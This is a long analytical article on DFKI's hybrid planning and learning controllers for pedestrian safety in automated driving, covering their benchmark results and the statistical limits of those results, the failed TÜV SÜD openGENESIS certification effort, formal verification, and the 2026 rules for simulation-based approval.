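Applying the formula to the 2019 averages gives about 2.0 serious injuries per 1,000 scenes for the reactive controller, 3.5 for HyLEAP, 4.0 for the planner and 6.4 for the learner. These figures are rough because the calculation uses mean speeds and the formula gives a 4% risk even at a standstill. The reactive controller, the simplest method, could well have been the safest by this measure, though it added about two seconds per trip.

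The ranking changed when four pedestrians crossed from both sides. HyLEAP crashed in 6.32% of these scenes and had near misses in 10.84%, compared with 10.92% and 28.43% for the reactive controller. By the same formula, HyLEAP would cause about 5.8 serious injuries per 1,000 scenes and the reactive controller 9.3. At the left turn, HyLEAP also crashed less often than either of its components, in 4.34% of scenes compared with 5.64% for the planner and 10.87% for the learner. The evidence for combining the planner and the learner is therefore stronger in complicated scenes than on average.

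When a pedestrian was about 35 m away and walking slower than 0.8 m/s, the planner sometimes failed to sample a crash and kept its speed until it was too late to brake. The learner stopped correctly for slow, distant pedestrians but often accelerated again too early. HyLEAP switched back and forth between braking and overtaking when a pedestrian 10 to 20 m ahead walked slower than 0.5 m/s.

### HyLEAR

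HyLEAR does the reverse and uses the planner to train the network. During training, it gives the planner's preferred speed change a probability of 80%, and the network learns from the resulting drives. During testing, the network alone sets the speed. A path planner handles the steering by comparing three routes on estimated risk and a ranked list of rules. The top rule forbids driving on the pavement, but the car may break it if no other route has acceptable risk.

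HyLEAR took 72 ms to make a decision, compared with 216 ms for HyLEAP. Gupta and Klusch also call HyLEAR safer, because it had under 5% crashes and under 10% near misses in five scenarios, compared with four for HyLEAP. But on average HyLEAR crashed slightly more often, in 19.88% of scenes compared with 19.26% for HyLEAP, and it also had more near misses. HyLEAR's clearest advantage was in a scenario where the car can't brake in time and has to swerve, which it did by using the pavement.

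### HyPlan

HyPlan returns to planning during the drive and tries to reduce the computation it requires. A prediction model first estimates where the pedestrians and other cars will go. The planner then builds its tree as in HyLEAP, but the network supplies a confidence with each value estimate. Where the confidence is high enough, the planner accepts the estimate and stops searching deeper, which Pfaffmann and colleagues call vertical pruning.

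Pruning is safe only if the network's confidence is accurate, and neural networks are often overconfident. The group therefore calibrates the confidence on the separate quarter of the scenes so that it matches the actual errors.

| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPlan (hybrid) | 12.36% | 8.04% | 19.97 s | 161 ms |
| LEADER (hybrid) | 12.64% | 16.67% | 16.72 s | 267 ms |
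| HyLEAP (hybrid) | 13.29% | 13.39% | 16.46 s | 226 ms |
| HyLEAR (hybrid) | 13.76% | 14.15% | 15.21 s | 41 ms |
| NavA2C (learner) | 13.50% | 24.02% | 13.74 s | 105 ms |
| NavPPO (learner) | 14.64% | 10.24% | 12.74 s | 33 ms |
| IS-DESPOT (planner) | 18.43% | 18.94% | 16.91 s | 251 ms |

HyPlan had the lowest rates of crashes and near misses. It did much better than the pure planner, but its crash rate was only 0.28 percentage points lower than that of LEADER, a hybrid from another group. With about 11,500 test scenes, each crash rate has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so that difference could easily be chance, though the reduction in near misses is more convincing.

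HyPlan took 18% longer to reach the goal than the pure planner and 57% longer than NavPPO, which Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Caution around pedestrians is reasonable, but it makes the crash results harder to compare, because slower cars hit fewer people whatever software they use. A fairer test would slow the other methods down to the same journey time and then compare crashes.

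HyPlan needed 36% less computing time than the pure planner but about five times as much as NavPPO. Each decision takes 161 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 m. HyPlan saves time by searching a far smaller tree, averaging 16 nodes and a depth of about two, compared with 543 nodes and a depth of about nine for the pure planner. It still plans, but relies mostly on the network to look ahead. Evaluating the network took 117 of HyPlan's 150 ms of planning time.

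The group also ran ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes:

- Without pruning but with calibration, HyPlan was at its safest and slowest.
- Without calibration, the search stopped too early too often. This variant was the fastest and the least safe.
- Path prediction made driving marginally safer and the search smaller, but added slightly to the execution time.

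In the first result, pruning saved time but made the system somewhat less safe, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it saves time "without compromising safety". The full system was still safer than the other methods in the comparison.

The safety index is also unclear. The paper defines it as the number of scenarios in which a method "fails (crash or near-miss)" in 10% of the scenes, which would make a high score bad. But the paper treats the highest score, HyPlan's 7 out of 9, as the best result. The index probably counts the scenarios in which a method fails in fewer than 10% of scenes.

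HyPlan's crash and near-miss rates add up to an average of 20.4% per scenario, or about 184 percentage points over nine scenarios. If seven of those scenarios are each below 10%, they account for at most 70 points, so the other two must have an average failure rate of at least 57%, assuming that no scene counts as both a crash and a near miss. The index doesn't show this, so results for each scenario would be more useful. An engineer would want to know which two scenarios these are and whether any driver could have avoided those accidents.

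### What the scores can show

HyLEAP crashed in 3.01% of scenes on OpenDS-CTS, 19.26% on CARLA-CTS and 13.29% on CARLA-CTS2. The simulators, scenarios and test scenes all differ, so the higher figures don't mean that HyLEAP got worse. The benchmarks consist of situations chosen because they are dangerous, so the figures also aren't accident rates for real roads. The pure planner had the lowest average crash rate in 2019 and the highest in 2026, so a ranking on one benchmark is weak evidence of the ranking on the next.

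The scores also come without an ideal driver's score for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of HyPlan's crashes were mistakes. Even with no reaction time, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h, and some test pedestrians on OpenDS-CTS cross just over 4 m away. Whether the car can avoid such a crash depends on its speed when the pedestrian starts to cross. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) list the choice of scenarios among the main issues for this kind of testing, since scenarios can be selected for risk, coverage or representativeness. The DFKI sets focus mainly on risk.

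The benchmarks also test planning but not perception. The software receives the exact position of every visible pedestrian, so it never misidentifies a child or overlooks someone in a dark coat at night. Gupta and Klusch left sensor noise to future work. The simulated pedestrians mostly walk straight to their goal, which favours planners because their model assumes the same behaviour. When the pedestrian zigzagged in a 2019 test, the pure planner's belief lagged behind the movement, and the car followed the person to the end of the test drive without overtaking. More realistic movement, like that which Sprenger recorded, would make the test harder, especially for planners.

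In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice opening the US road safety regulator's investigation, places the accident near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said the pedestrian had entered the road suddenly. The regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the surroundings. A human driver could have expected a child before one appeared. The state in the DFKI model doesn't include schools or the time of day, so the benchmarks can't test for that kind of caution.

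### The case for hybrid methods

Many current driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Pfaffmann and colleagues argue that such systems are black boxes with severe predictability and robustness problems, and that combining experience with explicit planning greatly reduces these problems.

Ramesh and colleagues put recorded human movements into the CARLA simulator and tested three end-to-end driving systems. The systems had close to zero collisions per kilometre on the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard test with scripted pedestrians, but between 5.24 and 7.43 on the new benchmark. In 33% of the braking events of one system, InterFuser, nobody was crossing. That share rose to 64% when every pedestrian stood still, and in one case the car waited 12 seconds for a pedestrian who was not going to cross. When everyone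 crossed from the left, InterFuser kept predicting movement in the opposite direction and had 8.35 collisions per kilometre. The researchers blame unbalanced training data.

The second half is largely untested. None of the methods in HyPlan's comparison was an end-to-end system working from camera images, and Ramesh and colleagues didn't test a hybrid planner. Their collisions per kilometre can't be converted into DFKI's crashes per scene. Even in DFKI's comparison, hybrids didn't always do better. NavPPO had fewer near misses than every hybrid except HyPlan, and NavA2C crashed slightly less often than HyLEAR.

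Explicit planning makes errors easier to trace. An engineer can inspect the belief, the predicted paths and the branches of the tree to find out why the car kept its speed. HyPlan weakens this advantage because it searches only about two levels deep and takes the values at the ends of the branches from an opaque network. Some of this benefit is available without such a planner. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a learned driving model that takes a list of objects as input instead of camera images, so researchers can move a car or add a pedestrian and observe how the driving changes. The model achieved state-of-the-art results on several CARLA benchmarks.

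HyPlan could be compared directly with the end-to-end systems, because they all already run in CARLA. HyPlan would need a detector to supply the pedestrians' positions, and the detector's mistakes would then affect its score. The group's next step is to test HyPlan in a broader range of traffic, such as the scenarios in the nuPlan benchmark.

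## Certification with TÜV SÜD, formal proof and claims about coverage

Cars in Germany have to pass a regular roadworthiness inspection, which many drivers call "the TÜV" after the companies that do it. In 2018 DFKI and one of these companies, TÜV SÜD, announced that they wanted to inspect a car's AI as well. They planned an open, non-proprietary platform called Genesis. According to DFKI's *"TÜV" certification for Autonomous Cars*, the REACT project had three years to build the platform's foundation.

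### How Genesis would have worked

A company would upload its data and its AI module, and Genesis would test the module in virtual traffic. Billington (2018) reports in *TÜV SÜD and DFKI partner to develop certification for self-driving AI* that modules that passed would receive a TÜV SÜD certificate for functional safety. The partners compared the virtual test to the theory part of a driving test and said that a practical test was also needed before a car could go on the road.

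DFKI was responsible for producing the virtual traffic and divided the work into three problems. The first was what people do when they want something, such as to catch a bus that is already turning the corner. The second was how they move while doing it, and the third was what a sensor, such as the car's front radar, receives from that movement. Neither account of the plan gives a pass mark or explains how a tester would set one.

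Houssem Abdellatif, then head of autonomous driving at TÜV SÜD, wanted to know "not just whether a vehicle will brake; but why". An upload service would have struggled to explain why. Christian Müller, who led DFKI's work on autonomous driving, distinguished three levels of access in a talk for the project's first meeting. A tester can run a black box but can't look inside it, can partly inspect a grey box, and fully understands a white box. In *The GAP Between AI Development and Automotive Safety Criteria*, he noted that carmakers expected black boxes, but he set grey boxes as the goal and labelled white boxes "Scientific Utopia".

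Genesis was also meant to supply training material. A module trained and tested on scenes from the same generator could pass because it had learned the generator's quirks.

### What came of it

The partners took the idea to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, under the name openGENESIS. They first met at TÜV SÜD in Munich on 30 April 2019. The working group was formed on 18 July, with DFKI, TÜV SÜD and the companies iMotion and Incenda AI as founding members. Eicher reported this to subscribers in *openGENESIS* the next day.

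The group's goals were less specific than those of 2018. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse openGENESIS Working Group Charter* lists methods, tools and metrics for checking AI, and an open platform for training and validation data, but no upload service or certificate of its own. In the November 2020 version, sixteen months after the group was founded, the membership fees were still "TBD". Research institutes could contribute 150 working days a year instead of paying.

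*OpenGENESIS WG*, the group's wiki page at the Eclipse Foundation, lists only one established project, in which TÜV SÜD and Incenda AI wrote a white paper on how to label training data reliably. This work is useful because wrong labels spoil both training and testing, but it doesn't test a driving module, and DFKI did not take part. The topics closest to DFKI's research appear only as examples of possible projects. They include generating synthetic data on the behaviour of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and finding out which properties such data need to represent real data.

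The Eclipse Foundation's archive of the group's mailing list contains no messages for six months after a logo contest was announced in November 2019. Members began discussing a restart in October 2020, but the Eclipse Foundation terminated the group on 11 August 2021. In *openGENESIS Working Group Termination Announcement*, Corbett gave inactivity and the failed restart as the reason but did not explain why members had lost interest. The white paper is the group's only documented product, and neither the notice nor the wiki lists a finished tool, a dataset or a certificate.

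TÜV SÜD kept working on simulation elsewhere. Its *Autonomes Fahren im urbanen Bereich* (2022) describes the company's part in VVMethoden, a publicly funded project that tried to determine when a situation becomes critical, such as when a parked lorry hides a cyclist.

Müller's slides also list DFKI, alongside Volkswagen, Bosch, the German Aerospace Center and Fraunhofer, in a "multi-million EUR" initiative of the VDA, the German car industry association, to develop an AI platform. Such a platform is the shared data and software infrastructure around a learning system. Müller thought that openGENESIS should use one rather than build one. The slides don't specify what DFKI contributed. DFKI's work with the car supplier ZF on pedestrians in CARLA and its part in the SynPeDS dataset are better documented.

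### From a good detector to a safe car

Müller thought the main task for openGENESIS was to address the gap between what AI researchers measure and what car safety engineers need. A researcher might report how well a network's outline of a pedestrian overlaps with the true outline, averaged over many images. A more practical measure would be the number of objects the network reliably recognises. An engineer would want to know whether the network recognises everyone who might collide with the car, and does so early enough. An approval test might require that the car can rule out a collision in 99.99% of cases. A good score on the first measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the last, because an average can hide rare failures, such as missing a child at the edge of a van.

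Existing safety standards didn't close this gap. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in hardware and software, but a network may overlook a child without any such fault. A newer specification on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) addressed such limitations, but in 2019 it covered only driver assistance, and Müller considered its methods only partly applicable to AI.

### What 100 million situations would cover

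TÜV SÜD estimated that there are 100 million traffic situations for each fully automated driving function. Billington reports this as the number that may occur, whereas Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair, reports it as the number that the AI has to "fully master". Neither explains how the experts counted. DFKI announced training material with "high coverage of critical traffic situations". According to the press release, the REACT project was to identify "the whole range of existing critical situations", while DFKI's project page gives the aim as "a suitably wide range". The difference may have arisen in translation, but only the second aim is realistic.

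Coverage is a share of a total, and the total depends on how finely someone divides up the possible situations. A scenario with eight parameters and ten values for each has 10⁸, or 100 million, combinations. Describing the same street with five values for each parameter gives about 390,000 combinations, and using twenty gives 25.6 billion.

Knowing whether the eight parameters are the right ones is harder than running 100 million scenes. If each scene took 20 seconds, about as long as a trip in DFKI's latest benchmark, 1,000 simulations running in parallel at normal speed would finish in 23 days. But if none of the parameters represents a nearby school or a child who changes direction, all 100 million tests will leave those out.

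Random sampling avoids the need to test every combination. Suppose the car fails in a share $p$ of situations and a tester draws $n$ of them independently. The probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support Müller's 99.99%, a car would therefore need to pass about 30,000 tests in a row. DFKI's CARLA-CTS benchmark has roughly that many scenes, so this is a modest number for simulation. After 100 million tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in 100 million.

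The same formula shows why this is impractical on real roads. Dahmen and colleagues used German figures for 2016, which amount to one severe accident involving a child per 174 million km. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 520 million km without such an accident. A hundred test cars each driving 50,000 km a year would need more than a century.

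But the bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a car always fails when the sun is low and the child wears grey, and this combination occurs in one in 10,000 simulated scenes. The car could well pass 10,000 tests without encountering it. If the combination occurred in one in 100 real encounters with children, the car would fail in 1% of them. DFKI's benchmarks don't try to match real frequencies, so even a perfect score on them would give no bound on the accident rate in traffic.

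The tests also have to be independent. Thirty thousand scenes that differ by a tenth of a metre per second contain much less information than 30,000 scenes drawn independently. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the software, which is a difficulty for a platform intended to validate modules continuously.

Accident databases leave a different gap in coverage. DFKI took its first nine scenarios from GIDAS, whose accidents overwhelmingly involve human drivers. Such a database can't show accidents that only an automated car would cause, like a rear-end collision after the car brakes hard for a person on an advertising poster. In simulation, HyLEAR avoided some crashes by swerving onto the pavement, where it could hit someone who would have been safe from most human drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022)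 defines critical scenarios more broadly, including cameras blinded by low sun, failed connections and miscommunication.

### The case for targeted tests

Supporters of simulation can reply that tests should not be sampled at random from traffic, because almost all of it is uneventful. Suppose that one encounter in a million is critical. If a car passes 3,000 tests drawn only from critical encounters, its failure rate in such encounters is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. These failures would add at most one in a billion to the failure rate across all encounters. Random sampling from all encounters would take three billion tests to reach the same bound.

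This is a strong argument, and it justifies much of what DFKI does. But it requires the tester to know how common critical encounters are, draw tests from them in realistic proportions, and have other evidence that the car is safe in the remaining 999,999 encounters. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but testing only critical encounters would not reveal that a car occasionally brakes for shadows on an empty road.

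Müller also suggested reducing the number of tests by grouping situations into equivalence classes, so that a few tests can represent a whole class. Engineers can often see in the code of ordinary software where its behaviour changes, but a neural network may produce different results for two scenes that look equivalent to a person, so the classes themselves need testing. The standards body ISO (2025) has addressed part of this problem by publishing a method for judging test cases by features such as how frequent, critical and complex they are. The method also deals with coverage.

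### What a proof adds

In formal verification, an engineer describes a system mathematically and proves, without sampling, that it can never enter a dangerous state. ASR's Safe and Secure Systems research group does this using formal models and interactive deduction, in which a person guides a computer through a proof. DFKI's department page also describes hybrid verification, which combines the discrete steps of control software with continuous movement in space and time. The page gives the example of a factory, where such a model allows "guaranteed statements" about the whole plant.

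The same method works for a simplified version of the car and the van. Let $d$ be the distance to the point where a child could step out, $v$ the car's speed and $b$ its braking deceleration. The car needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, so its safety margin is

$$m = d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The software checks the margin every $\tau$ seconds. The car keeps its speed if $m \ge v\tau$ and brakes to a stop otherwise. At constant speed the margin shrinks by $v\tau$ between checks, so it can't fall below zero in that time. During braking, $d$ and $v^2/2b$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so the margin stays the same. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore always stops in time. The proof covers every speed and distance, which no number of tests could do.

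It also shows how slowly a car must drive to be safe. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and checks every 0.16 s, as often as HyPlan makes a decision, it may drive at most about 25 km/h past a van from which a child could step out 4 m ahead. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the child at about 17 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes braking at 8 m/s².

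Perception is the larger gap, because the rule depends on the car detecting where the van ends, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a van or a child in terms of pixels. Müller proposed connecting the rule to perception through contract-based design, in which a contract guarantees a result as long as its assumptions hold. Here the contract would guarantee that the car stops in time, assuming that the detector reports every van within, say, 50 m. An engineer could prove the guarantee but would still have to test the assumption on images, so the $3/n$ bound would apply again and the engineer would have to decide which images to sample. Müller listed as open questions how to derive the assumptions and how to verify the guarantees.

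Peter Liggesmeyer of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering described a related idea, which Hannover Messe presented alongside Genesis. Conventional software would monitor the AI and stop the car at the edge of the road if the AI failed. A small monitor is much easier to verify than a neural network, but it would also have to detect hazards such as a child in the car's path.

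DFKI does carry out accredited evaluations, but for IT security. According to DFKI, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has accredited its evaluation facility for more than ten years. The facility examines products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for such evaluations. The manufacturer states which security properties a product has, the facility checks them independently, and the BSI issues the certificate. DFKI therefore knows how certification works, but a product that resists every attack listed in its documents can still brake too late. Genesis never arrived at a comparable set of agreed criteria for driving.

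### The rules for simulation evidence in 2026

Regulators have since written some of the missing criteria. The EU regulation of 2022 requires manufacturers to show that an automated car poses no "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Manufacturers must also document how they selected their scenarios. If they rely on simulation, a separate part of the European Commission's rules sets out how to assess and document the credibility of the virtual tools.

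The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left that part unchanged but removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for cars that park themselves. At speeds up to 30 km/h, these cars must avoid all collisions with people who cross in front of them, and the tests include people who are hidden at first. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. On this wording, the size of the smallest child in the test depends partly on what the car can already detect, although the approval authority sets the pass criteria.

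A UN regulation will extend similar requirements to many more countries. The responsible UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system and, as UN News (2026) reports, show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The regulation isn't in force yet, but under the United Nations notice (2026) it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

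Neither set of rules prevents two authorities from judging the same simulator differently. ISO/PAS 34506, a specification published in October 2026, is supposed to help. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* covered the announcement in November. An assessor looks at how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The assessment covers open-loop tests, in which the car's decisions don't affect the scene, and closed-loop tests, in which they do.

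The scope of ISO (2026) excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors, and the performance of the driving system. Both exclusions matter for work like DFKI's. The first would presumably cover a model of how pedestrians walk, so a laboratory could qualify its environment as a whole and still need separate evidence that its simulated children move like real ones.

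There is no public record of a DFKI contribution to the ISO specification or the EU rules. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the ISO work, and Transport Canada paid for the underlying research. But DFKI reported in 2018 that it was helping to define standards at ISO and its German counterpart DIN, so individual staff may have taken part in related committees.

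The TÜV companies have moved on to tests on real streets. In June 2026, TU Munich's research car EDGAR drove three times through Berlin from the transport ministry to the Radialsystem arts centre, while three TÜV teams assessed it independently. The TÜV-Verband, the companies' association, planned the test as a rehearsal for a fictitious approval with a safety driver on board, according to its *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026). The "Simulation" in the title refers to the approval procedure, since the car and the traffic were real.

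All About Industries reports that EDGAR drove safely and the assessment method proved practical, but that the car still lacks the technical supervision required for a regular permit. Three trips can test the method, but they are little evidence of the car's safety, because even if all three were flawless and independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 63% per trip. The association also called for access to safety-relevant vehicle data, so the black boxes that Müller described in 2019 remain a problem for inspectors. Neither account of the Berlin test mentions DFKI.
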